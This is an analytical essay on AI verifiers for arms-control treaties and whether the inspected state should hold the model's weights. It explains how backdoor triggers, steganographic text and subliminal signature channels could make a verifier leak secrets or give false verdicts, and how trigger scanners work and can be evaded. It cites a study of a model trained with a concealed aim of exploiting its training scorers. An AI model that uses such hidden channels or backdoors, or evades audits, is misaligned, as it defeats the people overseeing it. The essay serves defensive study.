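# Publishing the weights of an AI treaty verifier: letting the inspected state check it without helping that state fool it

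## How a verdict-only verifier works and why each side distrusts it

A verdict-only verifier is an AI model that would read a state's secret evidence and report only whether the state is keeping a treaty. No state has publicly used one. The idea comes partly from nuclear arms control, where engineers have worked for about three decades on machines that measure a warhead and show a foreign inspector only a result. It also comes from more recent work on possible AI treaties, where researchers have looked for a similar device to protect program code, training data and the AI models themselves.

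The host is the state under inspection. It owns the evidence and may want to cheat. The inspector is the state or international body that wants to know whether the host is complying. The host gives the verifier, an AI model, a submission such as a radiation measurement or the record of a training run, and the verifier returns a verdict of pass or fail. Its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, determine how it reaches that verdict. Anyone who has the weights can secretly study the model, copy it, and run it on their own computers as often as they like. Whether the host should have them is a hard question, for reasons that predate modern AI.

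### The information barrier and its two tests

Checking plutonium is fairly easy when nothing about it is secret, because the inspector can read its mass and composition off a screen. With a warhead component, the same readings would reveal the design. *Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) describes the standard solution, an information barrier, which consists of equipment and procedures that process secret measurements and release only an agreed result. In the paper's version, detectors measure the object inside a closed shell, and a computer in the shell compares each value with a non-secret threshold that both sides have agreed on. A row of lights on the outside shows green or red for each comparison, and data can flow only outwards.

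The barrier has to protect the host's secrets while letting the inspector reach a credible and independent conclusion. MacArthur and Wolford point out that either requirement is easy to meet alone. The host could protect its secrets perfectly by locking the object away, but then the inspector would learn nothing. Giving the inspector access to every signal would settle the question but reveal the secrets.

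In arms control, certification is the process by which the host becomes confident that its secrets will not escape, and authentication is the process by which the inspector becomes confident that the verdict is true. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why progress on one can set back the other. A barrier that hides the measurement from the inspector also hides anything that might have confirmed the host's declaration. From outside the shell, the inspector cannot tell a working instrument from a box with a green lamp wired to a battery. Each side also wants a final private look at the machine, the host in case the inspector has planted a bug and the inspector in case the host has swapped a part, but only one of them can go last.

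Computers make this distrust worse. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, notes that the host will worry about malicious firmware and so will want to own the computer and vet it closely, which leaves the inspector unsure how to confirm that the code does what it should.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure in which the two sides design the instrument together and each keeps an identical reference copy. The host certifies several units. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and another to take home and take apart. If the host tampers with a unit, the inspector may pick that one to take apart. The procedure also depends on a rule that neither side may include a "black box" in the design, meaning any element that the other side does not fully see and understand.

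If this procedure were applied to an AI verifier, both sides would hold the weights, because each would have an identical reference copy. Revealing a threshold test does fairly little harm, since a host that knows the threshold still has to produce an object that meets it, or a convincing imitation. Revealing a neural network may be much more harmful, because a host that knows the exact rule can look for a crafted submission, which is evidence of a real violation shaped so that the verifier passes it. The ban on black boxes is also hard to apply to a neural network, because both sides can see every weight and still not understand why it gave a particular verdict.

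Inspectors have had trouble authenticating even much simpler machines. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. They mention one occasion on which the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no means of authenticating it. These instruments do very little. One of the best known, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, identifies an object from 16 numbers. The prototype that Glaser and colleagues built uses 12, which the host stores on a punched card, and runs on a processor design from the 1970s. It passes an object if the measured numbers are close enough to those on the card. The host also gives the inspector a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the card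 that would expose any later change to it.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction with a proof of concept built from discrete analog parts. The device counts neutrons only in a few chosen energy windows, so it never produces the full spectrum that earlier versions of the technique recorded. A large neural network would require each side to trust far more, while warhead engineers have been trying to reduce what each side must trust.

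### Why anyone would put an AI model in this role

Twelve numbers and a threshold are enough to check whether one object resembles another, but not whether a million lines of code contain a forbidden training method. The second check requires something closer to reading, and a host will not let foreign experts read its most sensitive code.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that an AI system read sensitive data, do a large amount of work on it, and output only a non-sensitive final result. The paper calls this "zero-knowledge" work, after the zero-knowledge proofs of cryptography, which convince someone that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. It uses the term loosely, and an AI system would not provide the mathematical guarantee of a real proof.

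Their main example is an "Evaluations Bot", which two countries would design together and then let test each other's AI models inside a data centre that both trust. Thorough testing can require repeated experiments and direct access to a model's weights, which is more than most states would grant to people working for a rival government. Scher and Thiergart expect that joint design could satisfy both sides, because each would have watched the bot being made and so could believe that it is competent and contains no hidden trigger for leaking secrets. They rated the general approach as of medium feasibility, with one to four years of development. They also warned that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that models would have to become harder to "jailbreak" (talk out of their rules).

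In the same work, Scher and Thiergart make the opposite recommendation for a different tool, the inference classifier. This is a small model that screens the inputs and outputs of the host's AI systems and labels them permitted or not permitted. One country would build the classifier and the other, the host, would have to run it. They recommend hiding the classifier and its judgments from the host to make evasion harder. The host would be reassured by checking that the classifier can send out only a small amount of information. Joint design gives the host the knowledge of the model that the classifier scheme depends on withholding. Each recommendation is sensible for the danger it addresses, but a verdict-only verifier faces both dangers.

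Later proposals describe the verifier's job in more detail but do not settle this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, including an AI reviewer that would screen all code at high-risk organisations and report only findings that bear on compliance. An inspector would have to be sure that the right review takes place every time, and that the reviewer is skilled, has no tendency to sabotage the inspection and resists jailbreaks.

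Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a verifier made of at least three computers sealed inside the host's data centre. The computers would come from separate supply chains, with one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each would examine the same randomly chosen records, and nothing would get out unless their outputs agreed. AI programs called "inspector agents" would judge whether a record shows forbidden use. Cankaya cites a protocol in which such an agent may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error, and lists the agents' robustness and the detection of backdoors in AI systems as open problems. Comparing the computers' outputs is a good defence against a rigged computer, but a much weaker one against a flaw in the model. The computers can be relied on to agree about a judgement call only if they run the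 same model, and then they will all make the same mistakes. This arrangement would also seem to put the model's weights on a machine that the host supplied.

The same tension arises outside treaties. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) consider any two parties who want a joint answer without showing each other their data, such as two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. The parties agree on a model, a prompt and a limit on the output, which in this example can only be "first" or "second". The model must retain nothing between uses, and both parties need a way to verify that the agreed model is the one running. Shumailov and colleagues argue that, with today's secure hardware, full verification of that kind in practice requires a model whose weights are known. But they also warn that an open model lets an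 adversary construct misleading inputs efficiently and offline. They sketch a partial solution in which a public model is used to vouch for a private one.

### A worked case: the Chinese warhead scheme

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a state nuclear research centre, is the most concrete published design for a neural network as treaty verifier. The network is meant to work without a template, the reference warhead with which older methods compare every other warhead. An inspector cannot be certain that the template is genuine, the template may leak secrets, and it covers only one warhead design. The network would judge whether an object of any design holds enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

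Low-energy neutrons split uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, but hardly split uranium-238. The fission neutrons pass through a plastic wall to an array of bubble detectors. These are small vessels in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, and they contain no electronics that could be bugged. An inspection would run as follows.

1. The host declares its nuclear material, and the inspector builds computer models from the declaration while the host supervises.
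2. Both sides simulate neutrons passing through real and fake warheads behind many different walls. They label each simulated detector reading 1 for real or 0 for fake, and train the network on the labelled readings.
3. Both sides seal the trained network.
4. Together they prepare numbered plastic rods and detectors. The inspector chooses among them at random, and the sides check that the numbers match.
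5. The host builds the wall. It is 10 centimetres thick and has 400 holes, of which rods fill 60%, in a pattern that the host picks and the inspector does not know.
6. The inspector switches on the neutron source, feeds the detector counts into the network and receives the verdict.

The plastic wall protects the host's secrets. In simulations, the array of 1,024 detectors showed the warhead's round outline only when the wall was absent. Because the inspector handles the scrambled counts directly, secrecy depends more on the wall than on how little the verdict reveals. This limits how far the scheme applies to a verifier that reads code or training records, because nobody has an equivalent of the wall for that kind of data.

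All tests so far have been simulated. The openly described test object was a simplified warhead with a 12-kilogram core of uranium enriched to 96.3%. Lyu and colleagues simulated one fake with the enrichment cut to 49% and another with 4 kilograms of the uranium removed. They also mention fakes with lead in place of fissile material and fakes made of loose, low-enriched parts. Loose parts with the same mass and enrichment as a real core counted as real, which they present as evidence that the network had not learned the secret shape. That is fair, but it also means that the verdict "real warhead" amounts to "enough weapons-grade uranium", which is not enough information for a treaty that counts dismantled warheads.

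It is unclear how well the network works. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, the researchers simulated millions of components and the network reached extremely high accuracy, but Lyu and colleagues give neither a sample count nor an error rate. The two fakes they illustrate also produced visibly fewer neutrons than the real object, so simply counting neutrons might have caught them too. None of the fakes they describe was an attempt to fool the network.

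They repeat the test to gain confidence, by analogy with a story about a cave. Someone who claims to know the password to a door inside the cave must come out by whichever exit the inspector names. Someone who doesn't know it succeeds half the time, so the chance of passing 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. The analogy holds only if a fake warhead has a new, independent chance of failing in each round. A fake that sits in a blind spot of the network may pass behind one wall after another. The host also chooses the wall, whereas in the cave the inspector sets the challenge. A host with a copy of the network could privately search the more than 10<sup>115</sup> ways to fill 240 of 400 holes for patterns that help a fake.

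Joint training suggests that the host would have a copy of the network, unless some further procedure prevents it. Sealing stops either side from altering the network later, but not from copying it beforehand. Lyu and colleagues do not state whose computers do the training, whether either side keeps the weights, or who holds them after the sealing. They may have regarded these as details for negotiators, but the value of a pass to the inspector depends on them. Even a host that kept no copy of the weights would know the training data and the method, and could try to train a similar network of its own.

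### A treaty with 1,000 submissions a year

Suppose two states agree to limit the training of powerful AI models. Each year the inspected state, or host, gives the verifier 1,000 submissions. Each submission is the record of one large computing job and includes code, logs and data that the host regards as state secrets. The verifier passes or fails each submission, and the inspector sees only that verdict. A fail leads to a closer inspection under rules the two states agreed on in advance.

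Such a treaty could tolerate honest mistakes. At the illustrative threshold Glaser and colleagues chose, their prototype would wrongly reject a valid object about once in 1,000 tries. An innocent host would then face roughly one false alarm a year, which diplomats can handle. Deliberate abuse would be harder to tolerate, because a single useful secret or hidden training run could be worth more to a state than the other 999 verdicts combined.

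Without the weights, the host must trust that the verdicts reveal none of its secrets and that the inspector has planted no hidden trigger in the model. If the host has the weights, it can privately test disguised violations until one passes, so the inspector has much less reason to trust a pass.

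## What the host fears: leaks through verdicts and hidden triggers

A leak is anything the inspector can work out from the verifier's output besides whether the host is complying. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), a computer science paper on specifying secure software, measures a leak as the uncertainty about a secret before anyone sees the output minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

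A treaty needs a slightly different formula, because the inspector is allowed to learn about compliance. Let S be the secret, C the truth about which submissions comply, and V the list of verdicts. The leak is then

H(S | C) − H(S | C, V)

where H stands for uncertainty and the bar means "given". If the verifier never makes a mistake, V is just a copy of C and the leak is zero. A leak through bare verdicts therefore has to travel in wrong verdicts, and for a compliant host that means false alarms.

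### Spelling out a secret in false alarms

Suppose the host wants to hide how many machines it has in a cluster, a number between 1 and 1,000. Its submissions carry job numbers, also from 1 to 1,000. The inspector's engineers have secretly trained the verifier to find the machine count in the records and fail the job with the matching number. Job 417 fails. The host protests, a closer inspection finds nothing wrong, and both sides attribute the failure to a verifier error. The inspector now knows that the cluster has 417 machines, which is about 10 bits of information from a single false alarm.

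*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program can leak at most the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. The proof does not depend on how the program works inside, so the limit applies to any such scheme, even in a neural network that an enemy built. A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts can form 2<sup>1000</sup> different lists, so they carry at most 1,000 bits.

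To use all of that capacity, the verifier would have to fail about half of the compliant submissions, and the host would walk out within weeks. The host's patience sets a much lower limit. If it tolerates at most five false alarms a year, the number of possible patterns is

C(1000,0) + C(1000,1) + C(1000,2) + … + C(1000,5) = 8,291,875,042,451

where C(1000,i) is the number of ways to choose i submissions out of 1,000. The base-2 logarithm of that total is about 43 bits. The table gives the same sum for other limits, and the chance that a verifier nobody has tampered with would break each limit by accident, if it wrongly fails one compliant submission in 1,000.

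| False alarms tolerated per year | Possible patterns | Most bits per year | Chance of breaking the limit by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 63% |
| 1 | 1,001 | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 500,501 | 19 | 8% |
| 3 | 166,667,501 | 27 | 2% |
| 5 | about 8.3 trillion | 43 | 0.06% |

A strict host could cut the ceiling to 27 bits by tolerating only three, but this would cause a needless crisis about once in 50 years.

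*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses the same count for a different purpose. It describes a procedure that answers an analyst's yes-or-no questions about a hidden dataset and shuts down after a fixed number of checks have failed. Under a treaty, if the host objects only when a sixth false alarm appears, the inspector has already seen which submission triggered it, and the ceiling on leaked information rises to about 50 bits. The paper also proves that limits of this kind add up over successive rounds, so ten years at 43 bits a year could leak 430 bits.

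### What 43 bits could reveal

Forty-three bits can identify one item among eight trillion. That is enough to locate any spot on the Earth's surface to within a square about eight metres wide, or to answer 43 yes-or-no questions that the inspector prepared in advance. But it is too little to steal anything long. At 43 bits a year, an uncompressed 2,000-character page of code (16,000 bits) would take more than 370 years to leak, and the weights of a large model would take far longer. A whole 128-bit encryption key could leak in three years if the host never changed it.

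These figures are upper limits, and the real leak would probably be smaller. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026), which studies messages hidden in a language model's internal signals, notes that a choice among K code words carries log<sub>2</sub> K bits only if the receiver decodes it without errors. The inspector in the example cannot be sure that the failure of job 417 was planted, because an ordinary mistake occurs about once a year. But for the same reason, one planted false alarm a year would look like an ordinary mistake to the host.

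The host can make it harder to encode a secret in the verdicts. Under the no-memory rule that Shumailov and colleagues set, the verifier can't store a secret from one submission and leak it gradually over later ones. Each submission would have to contain both the secret and a label, such as a job number, that the inspector can recognise. The host could strip the labels and shuffle the order. The verdicts would then reveal only the number of failures, which is at most 2.6 bits for zero to five failures, although a follow-up inspection would undo some of this protection by showing which record had failed. Shumailov and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not guarantee that memory was erased, which left operators with burdensome workarounds such as switching the power off and on.

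### How richer outputs widen the channel

These calculations all assume that the only information that gets out is a pass or fail verdict. Inspectors will have good reasons to want more, and most of what they want would reveal many bits of information.

If the verifier reports a confidence score from 1 to 100, with 51 or above counting as a pass, a compliant submission can receive any of 50 passing scores. Each of those scores can leak up to 5.6 bits, and a year's scores can leak more than 5,600 bits without a single false alarm, so the host's tolerance for false alarms no longer limits the leak. Attaching a score only to failures would leak less. Grading five failures from 1 to 10 adds at most 17 bits to the original 43.

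Written explanations can leak more than verdicts alone. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide a secret in ordinary prose. They split the model's vocabulary into odd-numbered and even-numbered tokens (words or pieces of words), and the altered model picked an odd token to send a 1 and an even one to send a 0. Their best model transmitted a four-letter secret, stored as 32 bits, with every bit correct 87% of the time, and a majority vote over three outputs raised that above 97%. On types of request it had not met in training, the rate of fully correct transmission fell to 56%. The disguise was also imperfect, as human readers who knew that some texts came from an altered model labelled about 80% of individual texts correctly. Even so, at one bit per token, 160-token explanations for 1,000 verdicts could carry up to 160,000 bits.

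The time a verifier takes to reach a verdict can also reveal information. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) gives an example from warhead inspection, where a short counting time would indicate a stronger radiation source. A language model could similarly be trained to leak information by delaying some verdicts. The host can close this channel by releasing every verdict on a fixed schedule.

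Digital signatures can also leak information, and this risk is easier to overlook. The inspector will want each verdict signed so that the host cannot change a fail to a pass before it reaches the inspector. In 1978 the United States was considering a plan that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge, and such signatures turned out to be able to carry hidden messages (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*).

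Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, shows how a sender could hide one bit in a message that the host inspects. The host has a key to decrypt every message before it leaves, and each one decrypts to what the host expected. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, which produce different ciphertexts from the same message, and the receiver reads one ciphertext as a 0 and the other as a 1. By 1998, according to Simmons, popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A one-bit verdict with such a signature attached could therefore leak a couple of hundred times as much as the verdict alone. The remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

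### Three triggers and who gains from them

A hidden trigger is an input pattern that makes a model misbehave in a way its maker planned. In a verifier, it could serve three purposes.

A leaking trigger benefits the inspector by turning verdicts into a code, as with job 417. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a related attack. Rogue training software records the secret settings of a training run and teaches the finished model to answer certain prompts with innocent-looking code words. The attacker later sends those prompts as an ordinary user and decodes the replies. This method would not work unchanged on a verdict-only verifier, because the inspector neither writes the submissions nor reads any text. The planted trigger would have to react to something the host submits.

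An accusing trigger, which makes the verifier fail a compliant host, also benefits the inspector by giving it a pretext to look more closely or to publicly accuse the host of cheating.

A clearing trigger makes the verifier pass a violation whenever the submission contains an agreed mark. It benefits the host, whose engineers or spies arranged it during training.

Experiments on AI judges suggest that it is practical to plant triggers that make a verifier accuse or clear. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, planted triggers in a model that scores other models' answers from 1 to 5. With full control over a tenth of the training data, they used one rare word to raise the average score of the attacker's answers from 1.5 to 4.9. They could also make the judge give a marked rival's answers the lowest score every time, but this is weaker evidence because 69% of the rival's answers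 already got that score. In a separate test on a small safety filter, the trigger raised the share of marked unsafe prompts that the filter labelled safe from 45% to 83%. The filter's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 93%, so routine testing would not have revealed the trigger. Tolk warns that performance tests on warhead instruments will likewise miss a "hidden switch" that has no effect until someone uses it.

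These were small models, and the attacker's access mattered a lot. When Tong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could only plant text on websites and could not influence the labels, the judge gave the attacker's answers the top score only about 1% of the time. If two states trained a verifier together, each watching the other, each would probably have less freedom than the strongest attacker in the study but more than the weakest.

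A limit on the verifier's output caps how much a leaking trigger can reveal, however the information is encoded. It doesn't stop the accusing trigger, which needs only one fail, or the clearing trigger, which needs only one pass. It may even make both harder to notice, because a bare verdict comes with no reasons to check.

### Does the host need the weights?

The host can rely on the 43-bit ceiling on leaks without seeing the weights, because the ceiling holds for every possible set of weights. This weakens the usual argument for giving the host the weights, which is that it can't otherwise be sure its secrets are safe. The host does have to check everything that crosses the barrier: the output line, the clock, the signature scheme, and any stray radio or electrical signals. MacArthur and Wolford made the same point about warhead instruments, where the properties of the protective shell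 matter more to the host's secrets than the parts inside. The hidden classifier that Scher and Thiergart proposed relies on the same reasoning. Inspecting the weights could help the host only with the bits that remain under the ceiling, and only to the extent that inspection can reveal a planted code.

The more information the verifier outputs, the more reason the host has to fear leaks. If the inspector insists on scores and written reasons, the output could leak thousands of bits or more. A limit that high offers little reassurance, so the host has a fair claim to look inside the verifier.

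Someone must also run the sealed machine. The host may try to extract the weights if the machine sits in its own building, but it loses control of the shell if the machine sits in the inspector's. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models in secure hardware that keeps the inputs confidential and produces tamper-resistant evidence of the computation. Such evidence could reassure both sides that the agreed model ran, but not that the model was free of hidden triggers.

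A host might reply that 43 bits are plenty if the inspector chooses them well. This objection is serious because the ceiling limits the amount of information leaked but doesn't account for its value. In the silo plan, ten bits would have been enough to point to one missile. A single bit could reveal whether the host has broken a rival's cipher. The host has some protection, because the inspector must choose its questions before both sides seal the model. The verifier can also leak only what the submissions contain, so the host can keep unrelated secrets out of them and change its keys often. A state would still be right to refuse if it could not remove from the records one or two facts that it could not risk revealing.

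False accusations give the host a stronger reason to want the weights. They can also leak information, because a hidden trigger could make the verifier accuse the compliant submission with the most valuable secrets, and the closer inspection would then expose far more than the verdict did. Running the same submission again would not help, because the trigger would fire again, and a second model would bring false alarms of its own. Rules agreed in advance can limit what inspectors see during a follow-up, and an inspector whose accusations repeatedly prove false will lose credibility, but one accusation may be enough for an inspector looking for a pretext. Shumailov and colleagues seem to accept that restricting a model's outputs is not enough. In their design for a business audit, a model reads a company's code and may answer only yes or no, but they still assume that somebody has first vetted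 the model for backdoors.

With the weights, the host could run every compliant submission privately before handing it over, and would see a false accusation coming.

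## What inspecting the weights can find and what it can miss

A private dry run of each submission takes no special skill, and it catches any trigger that reacts to something the host wrote, provided the host's copy of the verifier matches the sealed one. It misses a trigger that reacts to something added later, such as the date or a reference number that the inspector assigns. The dry run also happens only after the two states have signed the treaty and sealed the model. If the host warns of a false accusation at that stage, it will sound a lot like it is trying to excuse a real violation in advance.

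So the host would much rather find a hidden trigger before it accepts the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to look for one in a finished model. Weight analysis treats the weights as data and looks for statistical oddities. Trigger inversion starts from bad behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019 to find out how well such searches work.

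### Two ways to search a finished model

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. Planting a trigger changes some of the weights, and the analyst hopes the changes leave a pattern. The analyst summarizes each layer with numbers such as its largest and smallest weights, their average and spread, and the layer's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The analyst does this for a collection of models, some clean and some with planted triggers, and trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish the two groups. The classifier is then applied to the same numbers from the suspect model.

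One version works without the collection. In a model that sorts inputs into many classes, a trigger has to move inputs of every kind into one target class. The final-layer weights for that class therefore tend to add up to an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect. The test doesn't help with a verifier whose only classes are pass and fail, because an outlier can't be identified from just two sums.

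Trigger inversion does run the model, over and over. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this.

1. Take some clean images that the model labels correctly, and choose a wrong label as the target.
2. Paste the same small patch onto all of them.
3. Use the weights to calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to push the model towards the wrong label, and change it slightly in that direction.
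4. Repeat, with a penalty for large patches.
5. If a very small patch ends up flipping nearly every image, treat the model as suspect.

Step 3 needs the weights, which is probably the best technical argument for handing them over. Inversion also produces better evidence than weight analysis, because a successful inversion gives the host a trigger it can show the inspector, rather than only a probability that something is wrong.

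Text is harder to search for triggers than images are, because words can't be changed by small amounts. The usual workaround is to replace each word of the candidate trigger with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary, adjust the blend in small steps, and gradually force it towards a single word. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 entries, so a five-word trigger could be any of about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> sequences. That is too many to try them all, so the search has to be guided, and it can get stuck on a sequence that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

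### What TrojAI measured

The test team, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers. The models ranged from malware detectors with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the contractors received some labelled models to learn from, then submitted their detectors as self-contained software. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models with the network disconnected, so that nobody could study the test models by hand.

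The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trigger a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares one team's weight analysis with the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for the same round. A few entries in the last column come from related methods that look for side effects of a trigger.

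| Models under test | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | 0.99 | not listed |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Object detectors (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models (2023) | 0.95 | not listed |
| Navigation agents, fixed setting | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Navigation agents, varied setting | 0.95 | 1.00 |
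| Large language models | not listed | 1.00 |

In earlier rounds the best inversion scores were between 0.86 and 0.93 for image classifiers and between 0.92 and 0.95 for smaller language models.

The malware detectors are the models most like a verdict-only verifier, since they read a file and return one of two answers. The PDF and Android detectors were small, simple networks, and inspection found their triggers almost every time. The traffic detectors were larger image-style networks, and a clean one looked more suspicious than a tampered one in more than a quarter of comparisons.

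These scores probably overstate how well a host could detect triggers. The contractors had labelled examples from the test team, and no inspector will give a host labelled examples of its own work. Such examples can make a large difference. When the test team tried its triggers for the Android round against existing detectors, the best detector scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. The contractors, with 120 labelled models from that round to train on, reached 0.99. A host could plant triggers in copies of the verifier and train a detector on those, but the detector would learn to find triggers planted the host's way, and the inspector may plant them differently.

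Detectors also generalize poorly across network designs and datasets. One weight-analysis method scored 0.96 on object detectors in a round that used two network designs and one dataset. In the next object-detection round, which had more designs and datasets, it scored 0.52, about the same as random guessing. Someone planting a backdoor can also make it harder to detect. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that smooths the model's response around the trigger, so the step-by-step search has no slope to follow. It got past inversion methods of this kind without weakening the trigger.

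The tests were harder in one respect than checking a verifier under a treaty would be, because searchers had less time. One round allowed ten minutes per model, although several existing scanners needed about 50 hours. A state deciding whether to let the verifier read its secrets could spend months checking the weights.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Detectors often flagged models that were just badly trained, and Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural Trojans", shortcuts that work like triggers although nobody planted them. A host that finds a trigger-like flaw therefore has good reason to reject the model, but not yet to accuse the inspector of planting it.

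### Why language models are harder

A verifier that reads code and training records would almost certainly be a large language model. Reese and colleagues call such models a "security crisis" and say that older ways of finding triggers in them are obsolete. This seems inconsistent with the perfect score in the table.

Part of the explanation is that the perfect score comes from only 12 test models. If half of them had triggers, a detector that guessed would rank those six above the other six once in 924 tries, so the score is unlikely to be luck. But a method that misses more than a third of triggers could still find all six about one time in twelve. The triggers were also of a convenient kind. Each was a fixed phrase that made the model produce a fixed response, and the team included a model in the round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time.

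Weight analysis is harder on larger models. With the dataset and type of trigger held constant, one team's detection rate fell as the models grew. A trigger in a small model requires a few large changes to the weights, whereas in a large model it can be spread over many tiny ones. Large models are also expensive to make, so analysts have fewer to learn from. The PDF and Android rounds each supplied 120 labelled models, while the two rounds on detecting triggers in large language models supplied 12 and 11.

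Inversion is hard because there are so many possible texts, and the trigger may not be a particular text at all. Reese and colleagues describe work in which the trigger was a topic, such as computer science, so there was no phrase to recover. One method of planting a trigger edits the weights directly and needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. On models with up to 6 billion parameters, its triggers often had a success rate near 100%, with hardly any loss of ordinary performance. Someone with brief access just before the sealing might be able to use this method.

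The most successful recent scanner, BAIT, looks for the response rather than the trigger. If someone has trained a model to produce a certain sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next one, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT starts from each word in the vocabulary in turn and checks whether the model continues in the same way with near certainty, whatever the prompt. On 125 language models, about half of them with triggers, it had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods adapted for comparison. It needs the model's word probabilities but not its weights, and three of the 125 were closed models from OpenAI. Another TrojAI method looks for text that a model has memorised unusually firmly, and it also scored 1.00 on the 12 test models.

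Neither method has an obvious way to work on a verifier that outputs only a verdict. A trigger would produce just the word "pass" or "fail", which the verifier also gives for honest reasons hundreds of times a year, so BAIT would have no sentence to follow. The trigger in the job 417 example is a rule that compares two numbers in the record, so the model may not have memorised any rare phrase. Limiting the output to a verdict protects the host from leaks, but it also removes the clue that the best scanner for language models depends on.

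People may do better than automatic scanners. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score such models during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This is evidence that access helps, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. A trigger in a verifier might also be harder to find, because it could fire on only one submission a year, while the concealed aim was a broad habit that could surface in many conversations.

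### Triggers that no efficient search can find

In all of these experiments, a better search might have found what the searchers missed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a sufficiently careful planter can rule that out by making the trigger undetectable, which means that no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the model, so the proof doesn't cover searches that would take impractically long. A newer result by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, announced in MIT lecture slides (Vafa, 2026, *Backdoors in ML*), removes the limit on running time for one class of networks.

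The results differ in what they let the searcher see, and people who cite them sometimes blur this.

| What the searcher has | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any model | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random first-layer weights | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random first-layer weights | The sparse PCA or planted clique problem is hard on average |
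| Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a random first layer that compresses the input | None for hiding the trigger; a lattice assumption (LWE) for stopping others from using it |

The queries-only result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The planter adds a checker for digital signatures alongside the original model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a signature on it, and overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. Valid signatures practically never occur by chance, so someone who can only send queries will not come across one.

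Having the weights helps the host only partly here. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, so an engineer who reads the weights carefully might notice it. But they show that the checker can be a shallow neural network, which might be hard to spot among billions of other weights. Even with every weight, the host cannot produce an input that triggers the checker, because that would require forging a signature. Trigger inversion, which searches for such an input, is therefore certain to fail against this design.

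The second result hides the trigger from readers of the weights as well. It concerns a simple network that computes

verdict(x) = sign of Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>))

where x is the input. Honest training picks the first-layer weights g<sub>i</sub> at random, leaves them alone, and fits only the w<sub>i</sub> to the data. A dishonest trainer picks the g<sub>i</sub> from a very slightly different distribution. For one secret direction k, every product g<sub>i</sub> · k comes out close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, all the terms change sign, and so does the verdict.

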